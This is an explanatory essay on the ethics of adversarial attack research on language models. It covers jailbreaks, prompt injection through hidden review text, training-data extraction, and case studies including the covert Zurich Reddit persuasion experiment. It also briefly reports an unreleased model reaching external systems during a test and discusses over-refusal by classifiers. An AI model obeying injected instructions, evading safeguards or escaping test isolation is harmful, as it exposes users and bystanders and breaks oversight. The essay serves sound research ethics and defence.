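# Ethical principles for adversarial attack research on language models

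## What is attack research on language models, and why does it need its own ethics?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text how to reply to text with text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. So do AI agents, which can also browse the web, run code and send messages on a person's behalf. The companies that develop these models set rules on what the models may produce. Attack research is the deliberate search for inputs, which researchers call adversarial, that make a model break those rules. University groups, security firms, government institutes and the developers do this work, mostly to find weaknesses before criminals do.

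A working attack is as useful to someone who wants to abuse a model as to someone who wants to repair it, and the tests can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Attack researchers borrow from older rules for risky research in medicine and computer security, but those rules don't fully fit, partly because of how language models work.

### The defences around a hosted model

Most people use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers. The user's messages and the model's answers both pass through those computers, so the developer can intervene at several points.

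Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company safeguards its Claude models. During training, the company teaches the model to decline certain requests, such as those for malicious code. Once the model is in use, separate models called safety classifiers screen the traffic, each for a particular type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Staff and software also monitor accounts, a slower process that looks for patterns across many conversations, including ones that seem innocent on their own. The company can then warn the account holder or close the account. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes much the same layers, plus the option of sending a suspicious request to a less capable model.

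Engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment for policymakers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as a way to limit the impact when one safeguard fails. The layers also produce false refusals, the usual term for legitimate requests that a model or classifier blocks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest general model, switched a journalist to a weaker model in response to the question "What is protein?", as Understanding AI reported in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

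Open-weight models lack much of this protection because anyone can download their parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). A person running a private copy needs no account and can leave out the classifiers. The training is the only protection that comes with the file, and the developer cannot recall or patch the copies. Misuse of these models is harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, in its summary of the 2026 international safety report.

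### What the attacks aim at

Suppose a bakery puts a chat assistant on its website and gives it the ginger cake recipe so that it can answer questions about allergies, but instructs it never to reveal the recipe. If a customer finds a way to get the recipe from the assistant anyway, they have found a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and produces output it should refuse to give. A jailbreak that works on a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.

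Prompt injection could happen if the bakery's assistant also reads customer reviews on the web. A rival hides a line in one review telling the assistant to recommend the shop across the road, and the assistant does so. Training-data extraction targets text the model was trained on long before the bakery began using it. If that text included someone's private letter, a persistent questioner may get the model to reproduce it.

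These attacks harm different people. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, and the victim of an extraction attack may never have used the model.

People use these terms differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard catalogue of attacks compiled for the US standards agency NIST, covers both direct and indirect prompt injection. Cisco explains that a direct injection comes from the adversary's own input, while an indirect one comes through a third-party channel, like the review in the bakery's case. "Prompt injection" on its own often means the indirect kind.

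Red-teaming is testing a system by attacking it, to find failures before others exploit them. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 80 papers on the security of language technology, cites a definition of red-teaming as limit-seeking, manual and non-malicious. "Manual" looks dated, since researchers now also use programs to generate attacks. "Non-malicious" is the more important part of the definition, because a red team and a criminal may type the same words.

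Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge decides produced the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person but is more often another model. Anthropic, for example, has its models grade answers in safety tests and uses human review as an additional check. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker had. Prompt injections succeed about half the time when attackers get ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. If the attempts were independent and each had a chance p of success, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p would be just under 7%. A developer and a critic could therefore truthfully publish very different rates for the same attacks.

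### The rules that attack researchers inherited

The oldest of these rules come from medicine. In the Tuskegee study, which began in the United States before the Second World War, researchers followed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available. In 1974, Congress set up a national commission to work out principles for research on people. The commission's 1979 Belmont Report, which the US health department (HHS) still publishes, sets out three principles.

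Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. It requires informed consent, which is valid only if subjects have the relevant information, understand it and agree freely. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms, so they must assess risks systematically before the work starts. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission recalled that in the nineteenth century poor ward patients served as research subjects while private patients received most of the improved care.

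American ethics boards apply these principles to research on "human subjects", roughly people with whom the researcher interacts or about whom the researcher collects identifiable private information. Much computing research appears to involve only machines. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, therefore proposed a different test: whether the work could harm humans, subjects or not. They kept the Belmont principles and stretched them:

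- Respect for persons extends to people who are not the target of the research but feel its effects. Asking them all may be impossible (nobody can get consent from the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers), and a review board can then waive consent if the risk is minimal and other conditions hold.
- Beneficence includes thinking about how malicious actors might use the published results.
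- Justice rules out targeting groups for convenience. It also bears on publishing flaws, because attackers may exploit the information faster than defenders can act on it.
- Respect for law and public interest is new. Researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about methods and results, and answer for what they do.

The last item was already implicit in beneficence. Dittrich and Kenneally's group listed it separately because communications laws are numerous and sometimes contradict one another, and because the law and the public interest can diverge.

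Review boards have been slow to follow. In a widely discussed case, researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux operating system, without the developers' consent, to see whether such flaws could get in. Their ethics board decided that this was not human-subjects research, and the researchers later withdrew the paper. *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case and reviews all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024. Those papers often reported board approval and responsible disclosure but included little discussion of how harms weighed against benefits. The Department of Homeland Security has archived the Menlo Report without naming a replacement.

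Computer security adds the practice of coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the affected company privately and gives it time to fix the problem before publishing. People disagree about whom to tell and how long to wait. Lent and colleagues explain that the aim is to be transparent without helping attackers, since the company will hopefully have fixed the flaw by the time it is published.

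None of this settles cases in which the principles conflict. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) constructed such cases in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. In one, researchers must decide whether to tell the public about a flaw they found in a wireless medical implant. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but its manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update it. By stipulation, no one will ever exploit the flaw, and publishing it would teach the field nothing.

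Someone who weighs consequences will not disclose the vulnerability, because some patients would then refuse the implant or have it removed, and lose years of life, while others would keep it and live in fear of an attack that never comes. Someone who starts from rights will disclose it, because patients are entitled to make informed decisions about their own bodies, even if most would rather not know.

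Kohno and colleagues admit that the stipulations are artificial. If there were a real chance of exploitation, the rights of the patients whose devices attackers would compromise would also matter. But the disagreement was familiar to the security researchers on the team, who had repeatedly sat on conference committees that could not agree whether a paper was ethical, and had lacked the language to explain why. Citing Belmont or Menlo does not resolve such disagreements, because both documents contain both ways of thinking, and a researcher who cites them still has to decide which principle takes priority.

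### Where language models differ from ordinary software

Flaws without a clean patch are close to normal in language models, whereas in computer security they are unusual cases, such as an implant that nobody can update. A programmer can often trace an ordinary bug to particular lines of code, correct them and send out an update. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, so there are no such lines to correct. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". After Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, in an episode that led to a brief suspension of the model, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This repair was partial, and it inconveniences other users because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding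 and debugging. Coordinated disclosure assumes that a fix will be ready by the end of the waiting period, but for models there may be only a partial fix with side effects, or no fix at all for open-weight copies already in circulation.

People also disagree about what counts as harmful. Security professionals argue about how serious a bug is, but they can usually agree that a stranger should not be able to read the payroll file. With a model, the same answer may be safe to give one person and dangerous to give another. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and puts penetration testing (authorised break-ins that expose weak points) in the second most dangerous. The company accepts that this is everyday professional work, and that whether a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and under what authorisation. Classifiers mostly cannot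 detect this, so Anthropic blocks such requests for now, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests in this margin may endanger no one, but a judge working from the company's rules would score it as a success, so what the success rate measures depends on which requests the company chooses to block.

The output of a successful attack can itself be harmful. A tester who breaks into a program can usually prove it with something harmless, such as making the calculator open, but the natural proof that a jailbreak works is the forbidden text. A file of successful attempts may contain working attack code, abuse aimed at a minority or somebody's private data, and it stays dangerous for as long as it exists. *The Menlo Report* advises researchers to destroy risky records after a reasonable retention period, but this makes it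 harder for others to check the results. Using a harmless target like the ginger cake avoids the problem but doesn't show whether the attack would work on harmful requests.

### Who has something at stake

Menlo's authors wanted researchers to identify everyone their work might touch before applying any of the principles. Their own list even includes malicious actors, whose interests count only as something to frustrate. For attacks on language models the main parties are these:

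- Users, who may run into an attack on a live product, whose conversations may end up as test material, and who live with the false refusals when a developer tightens its filters.
- Bystanders, who have no dealings with the model: the owner of a website that an agent visits, or the writer of the letter in the training text. An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during an internal cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
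- Testers, who may spend their days reading vile output and who, if they work without the developer's permission, risk their accounts and possibly a lawsuit.
- Developers, who bear the cost of repairs and the embarrassment, and who also control access to the models that outsiders want to test.
- Communities whose language or identity supplies the test material. A test of whether a model will produce hate speech needs hate speech about somebody. Lent and colleagues also warn that security work risks overlooking speakers of languages with few digital resources. The commission's question about the ward patients applies to both groups: whether the people who carry the burden of the research also get the protection that comes out of it.

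## Who can be harmed while the tests are being run?

An attack test can cause harm before its results are published. Testers may disrupt a service that other people are using, extract a stranger's phone number from a model, or deceive people who don't know they are in an experiment. The testers can be harmed too. Safer test designs often exist, though using one sometimes means studying a slightly different question.

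### Tests on live systems

The simplest precaution is to isolate the test from other people. This is easy with an open-weight model, because the researcher can attack a private copy. With a hosted model, the researcher can use test accounts that contain no real person's messages and set a rate limit (a cap on how many requests the attack program sends per minute) so that an automated attack doesn't slow the service for others. Test accounts matter even more for agents, because a successful attack makes an agent take actions, which can affect other people. An agent under test should be able to send email only to addresses the researchers own. Isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's unreleased model reached external systems from an internal test, so researchers need to check that it works.

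The obvious way to test prompt injection, leaving instructions on a web page for an agent to read, can affect people outside the study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether shopping assistants obey hidden text in bakery reviews, and posts such text on a real review site. Any assistant that visits the page may obey it, including one working for a customer who isn't part of the study. The researcher can't warn that customer, and archives may keep copies of the page after it comes down.

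Researchers can test whether an agent obeys a hidden instruction with just a copy of the site on their own machine, visited only by their own agent. This doesn't measure how often agents encounter such instructions in ordinary use. If a study needs a public page, researchers can use a harmless instruction, such as one telling the agent to add a meaningless word to its answer.

Some research has to involve live systems. Lent and colleagues give the example of a team that scanned web traffic to study how the war with Russia was affecting Ukraine's critical infrastructure. A careless scan could have disabled systems that civilians relied on. The team made sure traffic kept flowing, let end users opt out and protected the sensitive data it found. It also worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publication.

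### The Linux patches

The experiment with deliberately flawed Linux code also used a live system, the process developers use to review every proposed change, or patch. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota disguised the flaws as small repairs and submitted them from anonymous email addresses in August 2020.

The conference that had accepted their paper later investigated, and its programme committee published a statement tracing five patches (IEEE S&P, 2021). One was unrelated to the study and was sent by accident. Another turned out to be valid, and the developers accepted it. The other three contained bugs and were rejected, though not necessarily because the developers had spotted the bugs. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) gives a slightly different account, with four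 patches, none of which got past review.

No deliberate flaw reached Linux users, but the experiment made extra work for the developers. In April 2021 the same University of Minnesota group sent more patches, which were poor but, according to the university, submitted in good faith. By then the developers no longer trusted anything from the university, and they rechecked more than 150 patches it had submitted over the years. Sharma's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that this took more than 80 people. A senior maintainer reversed 37 of the patches.

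Readers commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), a news item on the Linux Foundation's inquiry, argued about whether this was an experiment on human beings. One compared the patches to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff, and thought that talk of human experimentation trivialised real medical abuses. Another replied that somebody senior has authorised a phishing test, and that staff have usually agreed to such monitoring as a condition of employment. One of the researchers who had first complained to the conference argued that an experiment also does harm if it wastes people's time without their consent. The phishing comparison suggests a better design, in which someone with authority over Linux approves the test and the individual reviewers don't know when it will come.

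The conference committee preferred a controlled experiment on a simulated open-source project, which it believed would have had equal or better scientific value with much less potential for harm. Three buggy patches were too few to show much about how often such an attack succeeds. Even if the developers had rejected all three because of the bugs, an attacker with a 63% success rate would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). In a simulated project, the researchers could have recruited reviewers who agreed to take part, planted dozens of flaws and counted how many got through.

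The researchers did not ask the Linux developers for consent or debrief them afterwards. They went to their ethics board only when the conference chairs told them to, after the experiment was over and the paper had been accepted, and the committee now calls that sequence a mistake.

### Covert persuasion on Reddit

The University of Zurich's experiment tested a model's ability to persuade people rather than its safeguards, but like attack research, it aimed to find out what a malicious user could do. It took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone.

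*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous summary of the experiment, reports that for some posts a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. Models then drafted 16 replies, another model chose one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a random delay. Replies based on a personal profile earned deltas, which users award for changing their view, 18% of the time, against 3% for human commenters. Replies written without a profile earned them 17% of the time, with margins of error that overlap almost completely, so profiling people, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference.

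The accounts also pretended to be people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released and found that the accounts claimed some identity or personal experience of their own in 43% of them. The researchers also misled the model, telling it in its profiling instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about privacy, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

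The researchers said in their defence that people on this forum ask for counterarguments, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that a team member had checked every comment for harmful content. The university judged the risks minimal. But checking the text could not remove the main harm, which came from misleading readers about who was speaking. A reply about sexual assault can be polite and accurate and still deceive a reader who believes it comes from a survivor. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, said the forum as a whole could also be harmed, because it may not be able to do its job if members can't trust that they are talking to people.

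Unlike the Linux study, this one went to an ethics committee beforehand. The committee called the project exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and following it would have prevented the experiment from running as designed, because the forum bans AI-generated comments. Afterwards the principal investigator received a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

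Researchers can conceal part of a study from people who have agreed to take part. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited people to use it for everyday tasks. They warned all participants at the outset that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not say on what subject. They divided 3,160 participants into groups, and in one group the chatbot covertly argued against each person's own view on universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. An alert system immediately notified the researchers of unsafe exchanges.

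Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues, who ran the study, acknowledge that people who know they are in a study may be harder to persuade. Their participants were also paid volunteers who knew they were talking to a chatbot, so we can't infer how forum members would respond to apparent strangers. But the study is evidence that researchers can study covert persuasion with people who have consented to take part.

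Other studies have withheld different information from participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to a conversation without being told whether their partner was a human or a machine. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had to expose some participants to claims that might be false. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to such claims received a corrective debriefing before leaving.

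Researchers can do a lot without live participants. OpenAI had earlier tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, and the subreddit's moderators contrasted this with the Zurich approach. Velez's team refined its covert instruction by replaying opening messages from earlier conversations, so people were not exposed to the failed versions. The r/ChangeMyView moderators have also said they are happy to give data and help to researchers who approach them first.

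Simulation is most valuable when a real user would be in distress. A researcher can test how a chatbot answers someone who talks about suicide by scripting the user's side or having another model play it, so nobody in a crisis receives a bad answer. A simulated user may be more articulate and consistent than a real one, so the test can show that a dangerous answer is possible, but it doesn't reliably show how often real people get one.

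### Personal data from ChatGPT

People can also become part of an experiment because of something they wrote years earlier. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found a prompt that made the ChatGPT of the time stop responding in its usual way and reproduce passages from its training data. The attack cost $200 in fees, recovered more than 10,000 passages and exposed personal details of dozens of people. The researchers searched 15,000 outputs for details such as phone numbers and home addresses, checked the matches against a large collection of web text and found genuine personal information in 16.9% of the outputs.

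The researchers found the flaw on 11 July 2023, told OpenAI on 30 August and then allowed 90 days before publishing. As far as they knew, the attack didn't work on any other commercial model. Their ethics statement covers what they told the developers and when, but doesn't mention the people whose details the attack exposed.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, took more care over this. They attacked GPT-2 because OpenAI had released the model and had built its training data from public web pages, so anything they extracted was already online. They still treated it as sensitive, reasoning that someone who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project hasn't agreed to have a chatbot give it to strangers. They partly masked the personal details in the paper. The main example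 came from one person's contact information, and they got that person's permission beforehand.

Nasr's team tested several public models, but they also had a good reason to attack ChatGPT, a commercial one. Tests on public models alone would have missed the problem in ChatGPT, whose chat training hid what it had memorised. When the researchers gave it the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already reproduced under attack, it completed only 3.5% of them.

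Measuring the personal data may not have required 15,000 outputs. If the outputs were a random sample, the margin of error on the share containing personal details, 16.9%, is about 0.6 percentage points. A sample of 600 would have had a margin of about 3 points, which is precise enough to show a serious leak, and would have produced roughly 100 outputs with personal details instead of 2,500. Estimating the total amount of memorised text takes far more data, but a program can count matching passages without anyone reading them.

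Researchers who control the training can avoid using real people's data by planting canaries, which are records invented for the test. They might add an invented customer with a random nine-digit account number to the training text and later try to extract the number. There are a billion possible numbers, so if the model produces the right one, it has almost certainly memorised it, and the leak harms no one. To test prompt injection, researchers can put the invented customer's record in a test mailbox and see whether an attack extracts it. However, outsiders can't easily plant canaries in a commercial model's training data. A model may also memorise a record that appears once less readily than one copied across many web pages, so canaries should appear about as often as the real records they represent.

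When a model outputs real data, the researchers can record what kind it was, mask the details and delete the original once they have checked it. They can treat other harmful output, such as working attack code, in much the same way. Some material is illegal even to possess, so deleting it afterwards is not enough, and researchers need legal advice before they start a test that might produce it.

### Why an ethics board may have nothing to say

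An attack study often appears to have no human subjects, since a researcher types and a model answers. Computer science experiments generally don't go through ethics review, according to Times Higher Education's *Minnesota seeks rethink on computing ethics after Linux sting*. The Minnesota board had an incomplete description of the Linux study when it ruled out human subjects, but a better one might not have changed its decision. Even after a long investigation, the conference committee could not agree whether the study was formally human-subjects research, though it had no doubt that the experiment violated people's autonomy.

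A board that finds a study outside its remit has declined to judge whether the study is harmless. Another common verdict in the United States is "exempt", which means the study involves people but falls into a category that doesn't need full review. The boards at Yale and Columbia exempted Velez's experiment, and MIT's board exempted the conspiracy study, but both teams still obtained consent.

Ethics boards cover every discipline in a university and often know little about computer security, as Sri Ramulu and colleagues explain, and some decline to consider questions about disclosing flaws. Researchers outside universities may have no board to ask. In Zurich, the committee saw what was wrong but could only advise. It now plans stricter reviews and wants to coordinate with online communities before experiments begin.

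Security conferences have started to run ethics checks of their own, but these take place after the experiment is over, and they can miss problems. The Linux paper's review scores put it in the top 5% of submissions, and nobody followed up when one reviewer briefly raised an ethical concern.

This leaves much of the responsibility with the researchers. Lent and colleagues observe that most of them have no mandate from any organisation to look for flaws and are not directly accountable to the people their work affects. Researchers can at least look for someone who speaks for those people. Reddit's moderators could have been asked, as could the maintainers of Linux. If researchers don't ask because they expect a refusal, they already have some evidence that the affected people would not consent.

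### The testers

Testers can also be harmed, and a review board may overlook them because they count as staff rather than research subjects. Someone on the Zurich team had to read every comment before it was posted, including those written in the voice of a rape survivor. Nasr's team extracted some sexually explicit material from ChatGPT. Testers who red-team for abuse or violence may spend most of the working day with such content.

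Testers also have to write some of the harmful material themselves. To find out whether a chatbot will help a stalker, a tester has to ask as a stalker would, convincingly and perhaps for hours, and doing it well produces a more disturbing answer. Content moderators see terrible things but don't have to invent them, so protections designed for moderators, such as blurring images, do little for someone whose task is to imagine what an abuser would say next.

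The Belmont principles apply to testers with little change. Consent has to be informed, so testers should see examples of the worst material before they accept the job. It also has to be free, so they should be able to decline a topic without losing pay or future work. Someone who has experienced abuse may be glad to test for malware but unable to play an abuser, and shouldn't have to explain why. The principle of justice applies if a company gives the worst topics to its lowest-paid contractors. A bonus for each successful attack, unlike an hourly wage, encourages testers to carry on when they would otherwise stop.

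Rotating testers between topics and offering them confidential counselling are sensible precautions, but whether they prevent distress is an empirical question. Rotation shortens each person's exposure but exposes more people, so it could reduce the total harm or merely spread it. An employer could find out by asking testers about their wellbeing before, during and after a project, and comparing different schedules. The answers would need to be confidential, since testers who fear losing work have a reason to say they are fine.

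Automation can reduce how much people have to read. Nasr's team used pattern-matching and a language model to pick out likely personal details, and a red team can similarly use a model to sort its results. People still have to check some of the sorting, and the cases they see are likely to include the most extreme ones.

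## May researchers attack a model without its developer's permission?

Someone who opens an ordinary chatbot account and tries to jailbreak the model is probably breaking a contract with the developer. In the United States they are probably not committing a crime, and the work may be well worth doing. The legal, contractual and ethical answers can differ in other cases too. A person who makes an illegal image on a private copy of an open-weight model may break no contract but still go to prison, and a covert experiment like the one on the Linux developers can wrong people without being illegal.

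### What the terms of service forbid

Before using a hosted model, a customer must accept the developer's terms of service, which include a policy on forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the usage policy also breaches the terms, and that the developer can respond by closing the account or taking legal action. A good motive doesn't change this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), writing partly from their own experience of reporting jailbreaks, say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. Some terms also prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, these bans could cover any program that sends a model thousands of test prompts.

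A company can close a researcher's account without going to court. Midjourney banned the researcher Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator plagiarised images. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those as well and kept the subscription fees. Researchers studying jailbreaks left Ernie, the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment because it worked best in Chinese and Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts.

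Suspensions like Baidu's distort the evidence about how easily a model can be jailbroken. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working on each independent try, and the company closes the researcher's account after twenty tries. The researcher then has an 82% chance of never seeing it work (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). A model may therefore have few published jailbreaks because its developer bans people quickly.

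It is unclear how often this happens. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which discusses both cases, also lists several studies in which researchers attacked commercial models without apparent trouble. The researchers who had to leave out Ernie tested OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Google's chatbots and reported no incidents. But a list of published studies can't include those that researchers abandoned or never started.

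### Testing by invitation

Developers do invite outsiders to attack their models. OpenAI vets applicants to its red-teaming network, commissions the work and chooses who does it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Under this arrangement, a company can exclude critics without banning them, and can pay for tests of malware but not of discrimination. Longpre and colleagues call company access programmes "an inadequate substitute" for independent access, because they represent few communities, lack funding and depend on the company's incentives.

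Invited testers also face problems after the test. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers listen but dispute how severe a finding is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Bounty programmes for jailbreaks usually also require testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

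Unlike outsiders, invited testers can sometimes examine a model before its public release. But outsiders can study questions that the developer would rather not pay for. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, place evaluations on a spectrum from in-house work through contracted testing to research with no contract. They want developers to support uncontracted research alongside the other two.

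### American hacking and copyright law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against breaking into computers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy applies only to prosecutions, so a company can still sue.

The policy also covers only *security* research. A researcher who tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women is looking for a serious flaw, but it is not clearly a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* lists discrimination, toxicity and inaccuracy among the subjects that existing protections may not cover. HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. Early in 2026, its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still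 said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. Researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, but the Librarian refused it in October 2024.

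The reasons for the refusal mostly favored researchers. Section 1201 protects measures that work like a lock, opening only for someone with the right key. The U.S. Copyright Office found that a model's safeguards don't work this way, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through without a key. In one study it cited, OpenAI's filters failed on 60% of phishing-related content without any attack. A jailbreak is also a prompt, and nothing in the evidence suggested that the system processes it differently from other prompts. The Office also thought that opening a new account after a ban was not circumvention.

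The Copyright Office thought the researchers' real problem was that companies control their own platforms, and an exemption from copyright law wouldn't reopen a closed account. It also worried that granting an exemption could do harm by implying that similar work without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these decisions, agreed with the Copyright Office about new accounts but not about every jailbreak. Chatbots often run on hidden instructions from whoever set them up. NTIA argued that using a jailbreak to extract instructions that a model was trained to keep secret counts as circumvention. If the bakery put its ginger cake recipe in those instructions, a customer who used a jailbreak to extract it would violate section 1201 on NTIA's reading but probably not on the Copyright Office's.

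A researcher threatened under section 1201 over an ordinary jailbreak now has a good answer. But the ruling doesn't change the hacking statute, and breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security is probably still illegal. The final rule in the Federal Register (2024) suggests that Congress or other agencies may be better placed to act. The exemptions last three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

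State legislatures have been regulating the developers of the most capable models. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by Disclose.io, a group that campaigns for security researchers, examined ten bills in seven states. Four of them, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut, were law by August 2026. None of the ten creates an offence for researchers or makes them liable, but none gives them a safe harbour, which is a promise to protect good-faith testing that follows stated rules.

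The group worries about an indirect effect of the bills, which it calls an inference. Most of the bills make large developers plan for catastrophic cyberattacks involving their models. Under Michigan's bill, such an attack has to cause more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which no authorised test comes near. But a developer has to restrict the capability before any damage occurs, and a cautious company will refuse more requests that merely look like hacking, including those from researchers who use one model to test other systems. Developers were already refusing such requests before the bills, so it would be hard to measure how many more refusals the laws cause.

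Connecticut's law has the most useful wording. It defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised *and* impairs data or a system, so the definition excludes tests done with permission and tests done without permission that impair nothing. But it doesn't oblige a developer to let either kind of tester use its model.

### When the evidence is itself a crime

In Britain it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, even AI-generated ones, so a tester who gets a model to produce one commits an offence. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in November 2025 that companies were "legally blocked" from such testing or faced significant legal risk, and so could not tell when their safeguards failed (*Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

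The government responded by creating a defence for authorised testers, which is now in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming. Under the scheme described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the Secretary of State authorises particular testers, can attach conditions and charge fees, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Testers who break the conditions may be fined under a new criminal offence. In *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025), CARE expects the testers to come from technology companies and child protection charities.

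The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, but it did not immediately authorise anyone to start testing. The defence depends on regulations that ministers must draft and Parliament must approve, and the government's May factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), still describes it as a power to be used. In July, the law firm DWF noted in *Crime and Policing Act* that parts of the Act were waiting for further regulations. The scheme does not protect British researchers who lack an authorisation under such regulations, even if they have a good reason for the test.

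American testers can expect less legal protection. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that a federal obscenity statute expressly applies to computer-generated images, but only if they meet the legal standard for obscenity. Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, these exemptions don't protect testers from stricter federal laws. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to adopt a good-faith safe harbour, which would have the same limit. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal safe harbour. She says red-teamers now work "with one hand tied behind their backs", unlike the people abusing the models.

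*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a legal study, found that liability may extend beyond users to independent developers, researchers and company representatives, depending on factors such as the type of image and the model's intended purpose.

### Promises not to sue or ban

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. The technical one protects their accounts. Researchers need both because losing their accounts could stop their work even if the developer has promised not to sue.

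In 2025 Longpre and Appel, summarising a paper with 34 authors, described a version of the legal promise that is easier to apply. A developer would publish rules of engagement for researchers and take legal action only if it had evidence that someone had broken them, so researchers would not have to prove their intentions.

HackerOne launched a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim. It also covers unexpected behaviour that isn't a conventional security flaw, but it binds only the companies that sign up.

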